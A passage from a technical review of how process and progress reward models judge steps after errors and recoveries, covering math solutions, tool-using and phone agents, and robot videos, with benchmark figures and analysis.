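Math-Shepherd-7B accepted 73% of correct steps in the solutions with planted mistakes, but only 38% in the long solutions where the policy reflected on its own work. This fits the idea that reflective reasoning is unlike its training data, although the two tests also differ in their problems and labels. The Qwen PRM accepted more than 90% of correct steps in both.

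Math-Shepherd-7B may mark down attempted corrections even when they succeed. One type of planted mistake in the benchmark is a failed correction, in which an attempt to fix an error introduces a new one. On a score that averages performance on right and wrong steps, Math-Shepherd-7B reached 72.7 on these solutions, the best result of any PRM tested, compared with 64.4 overall. It also rejected more recovered solutions than any other PRM in the first test. Marking down every attempted correction would produce both results, and the benchmark has no matching set of successful corrections to rule this out.

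Judges can also place the first error too late, a tendency Li and colleagues found in the Qwen PRM and o3-mini. On the pens run, a judge that was two steps late would mark the recheck as the error.

### Which bias does more harm?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that leniency is the more harmful bias, and prove this for a simple form of best-of-N. Suppose a judge gives each solution a yes or a no, and the program picks at random among those with a yes. If a share p of solutions are right and the judge accepts a share α of the wrong ones and all of the right ones, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

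p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of solutions grows. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, that is 68%, and sampling more solutions can't raise it. A judge that rejects some right solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such ceiling. It only needs one right solution to get through.

If 30% of solutions are right and the judge wrongly rejects 73% of those, it still has a 99.6% chance of accepting at least one right solution out of 64. This may help explain why Math-Shepherd-7B chose well despite rejecting so many recovered solutions.

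The result is less reassuring on hard problems, where right solutions are rare and more of them may involve recovery. If only 2% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every right solution has a 73% chance of accepting at least one among 64 attempts. That chance falls to 29% if the judge rejects 73% of right solutions. The theorem also doesn't cover search that prunes unfinished solutions or training that rewards individual steps, where wrongly rejecting a recovery can do more damage.

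### Long reasoning with several mistakes

Researchers can control where a planted error occurs in a solution, but models' own mistakes may look different. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 long answers from three reasoning models in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Each answer is divided into sections, 16 on average. Annotators labelled every section, including those after the first mistake.

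He and colleagues found that about 68% of the models' attempts at reflection did not lead to the right answer. This share is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers selected answers that automatic checks had marked as wrong. Still, a judge shouldn't simply reward phrases like "let me recheck", because on these answers it would be wrong about two times in three.

PRMs did poorly at finding the sections with mistakes. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2 out of 100. A different cut-off raised this to 46.5, although He and colleagues thought that figure too generous. The model also did poorly on a measure that needs no cut-off, as the section it scored lowest contained a mistake in only 49% of answers.

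DeltaBench could show whether judges do worse after the first mistake, but He and colleagues do not break down the results that way. They did find that PRMs' F1 stayed fairly stable as answers grew longer. If steps after a mistake were much harder for PRMs, we might expect F1 to fall with length, because more of a long answer usually comes after its first mistake. The stable F1 is only weak evidence against a large effect, since the scores were low to begin with.

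*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions to recent olympiad and competition problems, written by three leading models of the time. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake. The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps, so a judge that guessed at random would get 50 and one that accepted everything would get 0.

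The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 42.4, and the 72-billion-parameter one scored 35.5. UniversalPRM-7B scored highest among the PRMs, at 60.3. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) had criticised the focus on first errors and trained UniversalPRM-7B on labels for whole solutions from a wide range of policies.

UniversalPRM-7B was worse at finding the first mistake, though, scoring 26.0 compared with 32.5 and 37.3 for the two Qwen PRMs. This is roughly what we would expect if labels for whole solutions help mainly with the later steps. But UniversalPRM-7B also had different training policies and a different labelling method, so we can't isolate the effect of those labels from this comparison.

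*Hard2Verify* probably contains few recoveries, because the models had to write finished, exam-style proofs. Most steps after a mistake may be wrong, so a judge could do well on them by rejecting everything that follows an error.

Some PRMs have the opposite problem and raise their scores again when the error has not been repaired. Zhang and colleagues give an example where another PRM assigns high scores after a fatal error, while the scores from their conditional reward model stay low. The low scores are correct for that solution, but the conditional model could not have raised them even if the solution had repaired the error.

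### Prompted reasoning models as judges

Yang and colleagues did not run prompted judges on their error-free and recovered sets, so we can't compare the gap directly. But annotators who checked three such judges on the 800 test solutions approved 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. This suggests that a strong reasoning model can follow a solution through mistakes and corrections.

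The conditions were favourable, however, because the judges had the reference answer and the annotators read the judges' explanations. On DeltaBench, o1-preview, an early version of o1, had an F1 of only 27.0, and R1 had 28.4. GPT-4-turbo, which was not trained to reason at length, did best with 40.8. He et al. found that o1-preview often assumed an answer was correct without checking it thoroughly. Unlike the PRMs, prompted judges also did worse as answers grew longer.

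Later reasoning models did much better on the olympiad problems in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 scored 85.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.1, about twice the score of the better Qwen PRM. Weaker prompted judges were too lenient. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7, and Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest judges accepted nearly every step. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when it reasoned at greater length, but taking a majority vote over several quick judgments made little difference for a smaller model in the same family.

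These figures date from October 2025, and newer models probably do better. The results make it unlikely that the best prompted judges reject most sound steps after a mistake, but an overall score could still hide a smaller bias against recoveries. Prompted judges have a clear advantage because a developer can specify in the prompt whether a step that corrects a mistake should count as right, whereas a PRM trained on labels that stop at the first mistake has no training examples of how to score such a step.

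## Evidence from agents that use tools and devices

Step judges for agents have to score many prefixes that already contain an error, because agents make mistakes in most runs and often fail to repair them. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each step that contained an explicit error and judged whether the agent later recovered from it.

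| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps that are wrong | 16% | 29% |
| Wrong steps from which the agent later recovered | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected them all | 18% | 3% |

At the τ²-Bench rate, a run of 14 steps would contain about four wrong ones. The steps after the first mistake would include about three more wrong ones and possibly some right ones.

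Because recoveries are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge handles them. Across both benchmarks, the agent recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps. A judge that assumed the agent never recovered would be right about 81% of those steps but miss every recovery.

The recovery rates depend on how GPT-5.6 Terra judged each step. If it tends to overlook repairs, the true rates are higher. The rates also come from a weak agent, and stronger agents probably recover more often.

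Some recoveries are easy to recognise. In one run, the agent had to set a budget equivalent to 20,000 yuan but entered 20,000 in a field that takes dollars. It then noticed in its reasoning that the amount was in yuan and replaced it with the converted figure, 2,857.14. A judge that sees both calls can tell that the second fixes the first.

Li and Cai found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-8B's errors but barely changed its recovery rates. Their method, which also trains the agent on attempts to resume from restored states with a hint, raised the share of recovered steps by a further 2.5 percentage points. But Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly improved recovery. They started both models from the same errors, whereas Li and Cai looked at the errors each model still made, which may have been harder to recover from.

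### Choosing the next action on a phone

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, tested more directly whether reward models can recognise a good step after a mistake. They used AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on an emulated Android phone, where a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. They built each test case as follows:

1. An agent attempts a task, and Gemini Flash 3.0 finds its first error.
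2. The emulator repeats the recorded actions up to and including that error, which restores the state the agent left behind.
3. Five models each propose a next action.
4. The emulator carries out each proposal, and twelve agents separately try to finish the task from the result.
5. The actions with the most and the fewest successes form a pair, provided they differ by at least two successes.

A reward model passes if it scores the more successful action higher. In the pens run, a similar pair after step 2 might be "37 does not divide by 3" and "so 12 bags". Of the 100 pairs, 72 start just after an error, and the other 28 start from an error-free step for comparison. Some of the 72 may not follow an error, because about 9% of the steps the detection method marked as errors were false alarms when checked against human labels.

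Both actions in a pair start from the same state, so ranking them by chance of success gives the same order as ranking them by progress, which removes one of the ambiguities described at the start. But the test covers only the first action after the first error, so it includes nothing like steps 4 and 5 of the pens run.

The main reward models learned from UI-Genie, a data set of paired phone actions whose wrong examples are altered versions of correct behaviour. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability that the first action is better:

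1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training raises this probability for the action labelled better. Lim and colleagues compared these models with five agents that had no reward training. For those agents, an action's score was the probability that the agent would produce it.

| Scorer | UI-Genie pairs | After an error (of 72) | Error-free (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 128,000 samples | 90.4% | 32 (44%) | 17 (61%) |
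| Reward model, 256,000 samples | 91.5% | 35 (49%) | 17 (61%) |
| MAI-UI-8B's likelihoods | 73.6% | 43 (60%) | 17 (61%) |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's likelihoods | 74.4% | 41 (57%) | 18 (64%) |
| GUI-Owl-7B's likelihoods | 70.5% | 41 (57%) | 17 (61%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B's likelihoods | 74.7% | 36 (50%) | 16 (57%) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B's likelihoods | 67.9% | 37 (51%) | 15 (54%) |

The smaller reward model did no better than chance after an error. Because there were so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals for its accuracy are wide, at 34% to 56% after an error and 42% to 76% on error-free pairs. Its accuracy was 16 points higher on error-free pairs, but the data are compatible with anything from 5 points lower to 35 points higher.

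The drop in accuracy from UI-Genie to the new pairs is much clearer. Accuracy fell by 46 points on pairs after an error, but it also fell by 30 points on error-free pairs. A drop about two-thirds as large therefore occurred without any error in the run, and the 16-point difference could be due to chance.

Other differences between the data sets could explain the fall on error-free pairs. An altered action is often plainly wrong, while the two actions in an *AndroidFlux* pair come from working agents and may both be reasonable. The labels also differ, since UI-Genie teaches a model to tell correct actions from incorrect ones, while the new labels record which action led more agents to succeed.

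Doubling the training data raised the score on UI-Genie by only 1.1 points. The model got three more pairs right among those that follow an error, and its result on the error-free pairs did not change. We would expect such small gains if the problem is a mismatch between training and use.

Another reward model, which labels each action correct or incorrect, shows a larger difference between the two kinds of pair. It ordered 9 of the 28 error-free pairs correctly but only 7 of the 72 pairs after an error, with ties counted as failures. A difference this large would be unusual by chance. It is possibly because the model tends to give every action the same label after an error, but the published results don't separate ties from pairs ranked in the wrong order.

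### How reliable are the labels?

In half of the pairs, the two actions differ by only two successes among twelve agents. If two actions were equally good and each agent had a 50% chance of success after either one, the success counts would still differ by two or more 54% of the time. If half the agents had a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, this would happen 29% of the time. Choosing the best and worst of up to five actions makes a chance difference even more likely.

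Luck therefore probably decided some of the 100 labels. If it decided a third of them, even a perfect judge would get only about 83% right. That would explain part of the fall from 90%, including the fall on error-free pairs, but not a score of 44%.

The labels also depend on which agents finish the tasks. In a separate test on 80 tasks, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 27.5% when it took over just after the first error, but 67.5% when it ran inside MobileRun, a framework that helps it reassess and replan. One agent may usually succeed from a state where another usually fails, so a panel's average may be the wrong target for a judge used with a single policy.

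The agents' own likelihoods did somewhat better than the reward models after an error, but the evidence is weak. The best agent, MAI-UI-8B, got 43 of the 72 pairs right, with an interval from 48% to 70%. All five agents had also proposed the actions and served on the panel of twelve, so their likelihoods may partly reflect which actions suit agents like themselves.

Lim and colleagues suggest combining the scorers, because at least one of the five agents was right on 82 of the 100 pairs. But with five coin flips per pair, at least one flip would be right on about 97 of them. The larger reward model was right on 5 of the 18 pairs that all five agents got wrong, while random guessing would be right on about 9. These figures give little reason to expect a combination to work well.

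### How much a good choice can help

Lim and colleagues also estimated the value of choosing well after a mistake. They compared two ways of helping an agent. *Rewinding* returns the agent to the state just before the error. *Injection* leaves the error in place but carries out the agent's next action for it. The gain from injection is the success rate when that action comes from a recovery that worked, minus the success rate when it comes from one that failed. The table gives the average gains for 18 agents, in percentage points.

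| Steps before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good next action |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | +8.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 to 6 | +7.7 | +7.6 |
| 7 or more | +3.4 | +5.9 |

After an early error, going back helped considerably, while a judge that picked the better of the two actions would have gained nothing. After a late error, the choice of action mattered more than going back. The shift between the earliest and latest errors was 12.2 points (interval 4.1 to 20.8).

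The gain from a good action is probably underestimated, because an action can be part of a successful recovery without contributing to it. Still, the pattern suggests that a search that can delete steps would help most when the mistake is early. Accurate scores after a mistake are more valuable in long runs.

### Training a policy with an unreliable judge

Lim and colleagues used the smaller reward model to train Qwen3-VL-4B, and recovery improved in most of the runs that included error states, even though that reward model ranks actions no better than chance after an error. For each recorded state, the policy generated eight responses and the reward model ranked them, but the emulator did not execute any of them. Each run used a different mixture of 2,400 states. The table gives success on 65 tasks, from a normal start and from just after a recorded first error.

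| Training states | Normal start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| UI-Genie only | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| After an error only | 18.5% | 30.8% |
| 75% UI-Genie, 25% after an error | 23.1% | 24.6% |
| 50% UI-Genie, 25% after an error, 25% just before | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 50% UI-Genie, 35% after an error, 15% just before | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 40% UI-Genie, 35% after an error, 25% just before | 27.7% | 26.2% |

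Training only on states after an error gave the best recovery, raising it from 14 tasks to 20, but led to one fewer success from a normal start. The mixtures mostly avoided this trade-off.

These gains are small relative to the noise. Each mixture had one training run, and two earlier runs that differed only in their random seed scored four tasks apart on the recovery test. All five mixtures with error states beat the run on UI-Genie alone, but they were all compared with that same run, so if it was unlucky, all five would look good.

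If the improvement is real, the reward model may be better at ranking the policy's eight responses, some of which are presumably obvious mistakes, than at ranking the harder pairs in the test. A separate rule that withheld credit for ending a task unless a label showed that the goal had been met may also have helped. With this rule, a policy that tended to give up after a mistake could improve without any useful ranking from the reward model.

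### Human labels for every step

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. The tasks cover question answering, web research, tool calls and customer service. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

The labelling rules explicitly reward recovery by giving +1 for finding an earlier error and taking suitable corrective action. Steps that depend on an error get −1 until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves on to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. These rules are similar to the error propagation and error cessation rules that Yang and colleagues used in mathematics.

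The benchmark is therefore well suited to measuring how judges treat recovery, but Fan and colleagues report each judge's accuracy over all steps and don't separate steps before the first error from those after it. They tested 20 prompted language models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning turned on, did best, matching the human label on 81.6% of steps. The best of the Qwen3 and Llama models, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, matched it on 68.5%.

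A judge could average 81.6% without recognising any recoveries. If sound steps after a repaired mistake made up 5% of all steps, a judge that rejected all of them would lose only 5 points. It would gain points on runs that never recover, because the propagation rule marks many of their later steps as wrong.

The data should contain at least some runs in which the agent recovered from a mistake. Between 4% and 14% of the steps in successful runs are wrong, depending on the benchmark, or roughly 270 steps in total. Some of those errors may not have mattered, but the agent presumably corrected others. Researchers could use the existing labels to compare judges' accuracy on correct steps before and after a mistake.

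The judges also had an advantage over a PRM guiding a search, because they saw the whole run, including what happened after each step. Their instructions were to avoid hindsight, but a judge that can see the task was completed at step 12 has good evidence that the correction at step 8 worked.

### Leniency and the first error

The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail gave +1 too often, including to wrong steps, and had particular trouble judging neutral ones. Such leniency would tend to credit recoveries, but it would also credit steps that build on an uncorrected mistake.

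Some of the accuracy figures mean little. About 63% of all the human labels are +1, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63%, higher than most of the Qwen3 and Llama models. On BFCL, such a judge would score about 77%, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on scores 64.9%.

The best judge located the first error, or correctly found no error, in 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that finding the first error requires more skill than judging steps in general. But this score is hard to compare with the 81.6% accuracy on steps, because one is a share of runs and the other a share of steps. A judge with an independent 81.6% chance of being right on each step would label five steps in a row correctly only 36% of the time, and 65.8% is high by that standard.

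In the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower than overall, and accuracy in locating the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Long runs can include more steps after a mistake, so this drop is consistent with judges finding those steps difficult. But long runs also tend to come from harder tasks, which could cause the same drop.

The propagation rule had mixed effects on selection. Fan and colleagues used judges to pick one of eight runs on GAIA, the web research benchmark. Each judge kept the runs it considered successful, then used its step labels to choose among them. One version of the judge applied the propagation rule, and the other judged each step independently.

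| Judge | Overall verdict only | Step labels with propagation | Step labels without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 52.8% |

For the two stronger judges, independent step labels were worse than no step labels. This makes sense if a judge can approve many tidy steps that build on an early fatal error. However, the percentages fit a set of 53 problems, so removing the rule changed the results by +2, −7 and −3 problems. The experiment also measures only which run the judge picked, so it can't show whether the rule made labels after an error more accurate.

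Scoring agents by their share of correct steps can also favour agents that give up. The smallest Qwen agent completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on hard tasks. An agent that kept trying to recover would have had more steps labelled wrong.

In a further experiment, reinforcement learning on such labels from 800 of the runs raised a judge's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task appears in five runs, so the training and test runs may share tasks. Again, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from steps after an error.

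### Why recall alone misleads

A judge that objects to everything can appear excellent at finding mistakes. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, exposed this by pairing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. A script correctly handles refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk, and a program then introduces one fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

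*Paired discrimination* is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the fault.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter Llama, told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.012 |
| 14-billion-parameter Qwen, told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.829 |
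| The same Qwen model, shown only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.163 |

The Llama judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from sound ones. It still had the highest recall of the three judges, and its F1 was 0.852, which looks respectable because three-quarters of the runs contain a fault.

The judge's other output, the location of the fault, was more informative. It named the exact faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged. A judge can therefore have some idea where a mistake is most likely to be without being able to tell whether there is one. The same could be true of a PRM whose scores are too low after every error but still drop at roughly the right steps.

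The problem is clearest with the judge that saw only the reply. Four of the six fault types leave the reply unchanged, so this judge read the same text for the faulty run and its original. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but only because it also flagged the same replies in the clean runs.

Instructions also affected the results. On those four fault types, the Qwen model had a paired discrimination of +1.00 when it saw every step and was told to check each one, but +0.69 when it saw the same steps and was told to judge only the reply. A prompted judge's poor result may therefore reflect its instructions as well as its ability.

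Faults that a program introduces may be easier to catch than an agent's own. Mohammadi let the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge caught 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops in the artificial set. The seven it missed all ended with a reply that sounded as if the request had been properly resolved.

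None of the artificial runs contains a recovery. In one fault type, the agent requests the refund policy for a product that doesn't exist, the request fails, and the script carries on without reading the right policy. The runs therefore can't show how a judge would treat an agent that noticed the failure and requested the correct policy. Flagging such a run might be the right response under this study's prompt, because the judge had to report the first step that went wrong.

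Adding a repaired version of each faulty run could extend the pairing method to recovery. The judge would be told that repaired runs are acceptable. The useful measure would then be the share of unrepaired runs it flags minus the share of repaired runs it flags. A judge that rejects any run containing a mistake would score 1 on Mohammadi's measure and 0 on this one.

Repeated actions would be an important case for such a test. When the Qwen model judged its own 60 runs, it also flagged four that the rule-based checker had passed, and all four repeated a call. Some may have contained real faults that the checker can't detect. But an agent that has made a mistake often has to repeat a call with a corrected input, and a judge needs to distinguish that from repeating the call unchanged.

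## Robot reward models learned from successful demonstrations

Many robot reward models are trained mainly on videos in which nothing goes wrong, even though robots drop things, lose their grip and try again. Developers usually label progress in these videos by elapsed time, so the labels can only rise. A model trained this way can track progress through a successful demonstration almost perfectly and still raise its score while the robot is making a mistake.

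### From video to a progress score

A *progress reward model* is a step judge that estimates how much of a task a robot has completed. It takes a written instruction and the camera images so far, and gives each image a score between 0 and 1. Roboticists use "progress" to mean the share of the task completed, whereas Setlur and colleagues measure the change in the chance of success. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that pulls a misaligned connector back from its socket, which undoes part of the insertion but can make success more likely.

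*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that several later papers use as their main comparison. Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which processes the instruction and then the images in order. An extra token after each image collects information from that image and the earlier ones. A small network turns this information into probabilities for ten levels of progress, and the score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

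In a video of a successful demonstration, image t of T gets the training label t/T, so image 30 of 120 gets 0.25. These labels need no human scoring and are roughly right when the robot works at a steady pace and makes no mistakes. But they also teach the model that a later image always shows more progress, which it can learn without learning much about the task.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found signs of this shortcut. They normally tell their model the position of the first image only, so that it can't work out progress by counting images. When they marked the position of every image, the correlation between score and time on new successful demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the correlation that measures how well the model ranks failed, nearly successful and successful runs fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

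### A dropped screw

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, describe a run in which a robot assembles a model airplane in nine subtasks. It has completed six and is inserting a screw when the screw slips, 8.3 seconds into the subtask. The robot picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches for the screw again. Its recovery begins at 27.3 seconds, and the screw is in place at 37.2 seconds.

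To label such a run, people mark where each subtask ends and where the robot works poorly or loses ground. A program then computes the target

P = (k + p)/9,

where k is the number of completed subtasks and p is the completed share of the current one. When the screw slips, p falls to zero but k stays at 6. The target therefore stays at 6/9 until the recovery begins, and reaches 7/9 when the screw is in. The table compares this with a target that spreads the subtask's credit evenly over its 37.2 seconds.

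| Time | Event | Time-based target | Grana's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Insertion begins | 6.00/9 | 6.00/9 |
| 8.3 s | Last moment before the slip | 6.22/9 | 6.88/9 |
| 8.4 s | The screw has slipped | 6.23/9 | 6.00/9 |
| 27.3 s | Recovery begins | 6.73/9 | 6.00/9 |
| 32.3 s | Halfway through the recovery | 6.87/9 | 6.50/9 |
| 37.2 s | The screw is in place | 7.00/9 | 7.00/9 |

The time-based target gives about half a subtask's credit to the 19 seconds after the slip and about a quarter to the recovery. Grana's target gives the recovery a full subtask's credit.

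Grana's target values are partly a convention. The target falls back to 6/9 whether the screw slips early or just above the hole, although in the second case the attempt may have got much closer. The formula also assumes that the six earlier subtasks stay completed, so the target would not drop further if a falling screw knocked a wing loose.

Time-based labels can cause errors in a judge in two ways, corresponding to the terms d and p in the earlier bound for judges. If a successful demonstration contains a drop, the labels after the drop are wrong, which adds to d. If developers use only flawless demonstrations, the labels are reasonable, but the judge never trains on a drop, which adds to p.

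### How judges score retries

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, tested four models on 20 held-out real robot runs for each of four tasks. They marked when each correction began and compared the scores around that moment. A good model's score should be lower at the start of the correction than before the mistake, then rise again once the robot has recovered.

| Model | Correlation with time on clean successful runs | Scored higher before the mistake | Scored higher after recovery |
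|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.994 | 8.6% | 82.8% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 29.6% | 85.4% |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 32.9% | 91.7% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74.0% | 96.7% |

TOPReward uses a general vision-language model to check whether the task is complete. RECAP-Value learns to predict how far each state is from success. Qin and colleagues trained their own model, ReTVL, on labelled retries.

We can learn little about recovery from the last column, because a model whose score always rose would get 100% there. That model would get 0% in the column for mistakes, and Robometer's result is close to 0%.

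The comparison favours ReTVL because it trained on 30 labelled runs of each test task and learned the same fall and rise that the test measures. Many of the mistakes were also subtle, such as an imprecise grasp or a slight misalignment. Robometer can react to a more obvious failure. In one run shown by Liang and colleagues, its score falls sharply when the robot drops a marker.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can distinguish successful recovery from mere activity. After the same kind of failure, the robot either carries on without fixing the error, fixes it, or tries and fails to fix it. The benchmark covers 35 tasks in simulation and the real world. Even models that tracked progress well struggled to recognise successful recoveries. Some scores rose after a failed attempt or while a video played backwards. Corrective movement can apparently mislead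 a model that scores robot videos, much as the phrase "let me recheck" can mislead one that scores text.

### Rewound video

The easiest way to supply the missing failures is to edit successful videos. *ReWiND* plays a demonstration up to a chosen image and then runs part of it backwards. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed part looks roughly like the robot letting go of the cup. The target falls during the reversed part. If a 100-image video is reversed at image 60 for 20 images, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

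Zhang and colleagues applied rewinding to five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated tasks and to about 356,000 runs from a public robot data set. They tested the model on 17 new tasks, using runs that failed, nearly succeeded or succeeded. Removing rewinding lowered the correlation for ranking these runs from 0.82 to 0.56, but removing the extra wordings of the instructions lowered it almost as much, to 0.62.

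In a test on real robots, an hour of reinforcement learning with the full system raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With another reward model, success rose only from 8% to 10%. A person signaled when the robot had succeeded, so the policy did not depend on the learned score alone.

Rewound videos never show recovery, because they end while the robot is still moving backwards. The model trains on scores that fall, but never on a score that falls and then rises again. Some rewound failures are also unrealistic: a real cup may roll away or land on its side, while a rewound cup returns to where it started. Tan and colleagues therefore use rewound videos to teach comparisons between runs, but do not count them as real failures.

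### Comparing successful and failed runs

Robometer adds real failures to the training data without needing labels for how much progress each image in them shows. Its training set contains over a million runs, many of them failed, from 21 types of robot. Given two runs with the same instruction, the model learns to predict which did the task better. It also trains on rewound videos and on videos paired with the wrong instruction.

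Liang and colleagues measured the effect in scenes absent from training, using Kendall's τ to compare the order of the final scores with the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful runs. Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

| Training | Correlation with time on successful runs | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
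| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If no scores tie, a τ of 0.31 means the model orders about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means about 82%. The correlation with time barely changed, so a test on successful runs alone would have shown almost none of this improvement.

But these comparisons use only the final scores of whole runs, so the model doesn't learn from them when the score should fall or rise. A separate part of the network makes the comparisons, so they influence the progress scores only indirectly. This may explain why Robometer can rank whole runs fairly well but still score retries badly.

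Its result as a failure detector is also hard to interpret. The average F1 over seven tasks was 0.81, but 70 of the 100 test runs had failed. If failures count as positives, a detector that flagged every run would score about 0.82 overall.

### Labelling losses and recoveries

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) labels the moments when a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, in data drawn from about 100,000 recorded runs on real robots. People and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the runs independently, and a third party settled disagreements. On a subset of 8,146 runs, the human and model labels agreed on the main category of event 87.6% of the time.

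Event2Reward still uses time-based labels for successful runs without such events. Around a drop and recovery, it uses a different rule. Let pₐ be the model's score before the drop, pᵣ its score after the recovery, and m a chosen margin. For an image in between with score pₜ, the loss is

max(0, pₜ − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m)².

Suppose pₐ is 0.50, pᵣ is 0.55 and m is 0.10. A score of 0.45 during the loss gets a penalty, while a score of 0.40 or less gets none. The penalty only requires someone to decide that a dropped cup represents less progress than a cup in the gripper, not exactly how much progress it represents.

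To compare types of label, Nie and colleagues continued training the same model in different ways and used each version to train policies on four simulated tasks. Average policy success over the course of training was 36.7% with event labels, 19.6% with time-based labels alone and 19.4% when they added comparisons between whole runs. When they kept the same mix of data but switched off the event loss, it was 19.1%, which is good evidence that the event labels themselves helped.

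The judge was still far from reliable, though. On 46 held-out runs in which the robot lost ground and did not recover, event labels raised the share of correctly ordered scores from 41.6% to 54.5%. A third version, trained only on event labels, reached 58.9%, but its scores within a run were so close together that they gave the policy almost no reward to learn from.

In real-robot experiments, Nie and colleagues gave Event2Reward and Robometer the same five successful and five flawed runs of each task. After 30 minutes of policy training, average success on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with Event2Reward and 37.8% with Robometer. On three easier tasks, the averages were 90.0% and 81.7%, respectively.

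Adding a poor progress score can also be worse than using none. In one set of simulated tasks, policies trained with only a reward for success reached 66.4%, and adding Robometer's scores lowered this to 56.4%. Robometer and Event2Reward both supplied potential-based rewards in these tasks, so the result fits the earlier point that a bad potential can slow learning.

*Grana* compares training targets more directly. Cao and colleagues trained Robometer further on two assembly tasks, once with its original targets and once with targets that fall and rise again. They checked whether each version's score fell within three seconds of a failure and was higher again at a later moment of good execution.

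| Training of Robometer | Airplane | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 57.9% | 68.5% |
| Further training, original targets | 59.7% | 49.3% |
| Further training, Grana's targets | 70.2% | 84.9% |

Random scores would pass this test about 60% of the time, because the lowest of roughly three scores in the window is often below both scores around it. The released version was therefore near chance on the airplane, and only Grana's targets clearly improved results on both tasks. On a second measure, where random scores would get 50%, the new targets raised the share of good moments ranked above bad ones from 63.9% to 83.8% on the airplane and from 76.0% to 87.0% on the car.

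Better scores around mistakes also seem to help when policies learn by imitation. Qin and colleagues used ReTVL's scores to give harmful actions less weight in training. Average success over four tasks was 80%, compared with 63% with RECAP-Value and 41% when all actions had equal weight. With 20 trials per task, the difference between ReTVL and RECAP-Value is 14 successes in 80 trials.

### Policies trained without recoveries

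The same gap in training data can leave a policy unable to recover at all. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on four tabletop tasks, with 20 runs per task from a normal start and 20 from just after a failure. A policy trained on 50 normal demonstrations succeeded in 37.5% of runs from a normal start, but in none of the 80 runs after a failure. Adding 300 normal demonstrations performed by people left recovery at 0%. Adding 50 robot recovery demonstrations instead raised recovery to 52.5% and normal-start success to 56.3%.

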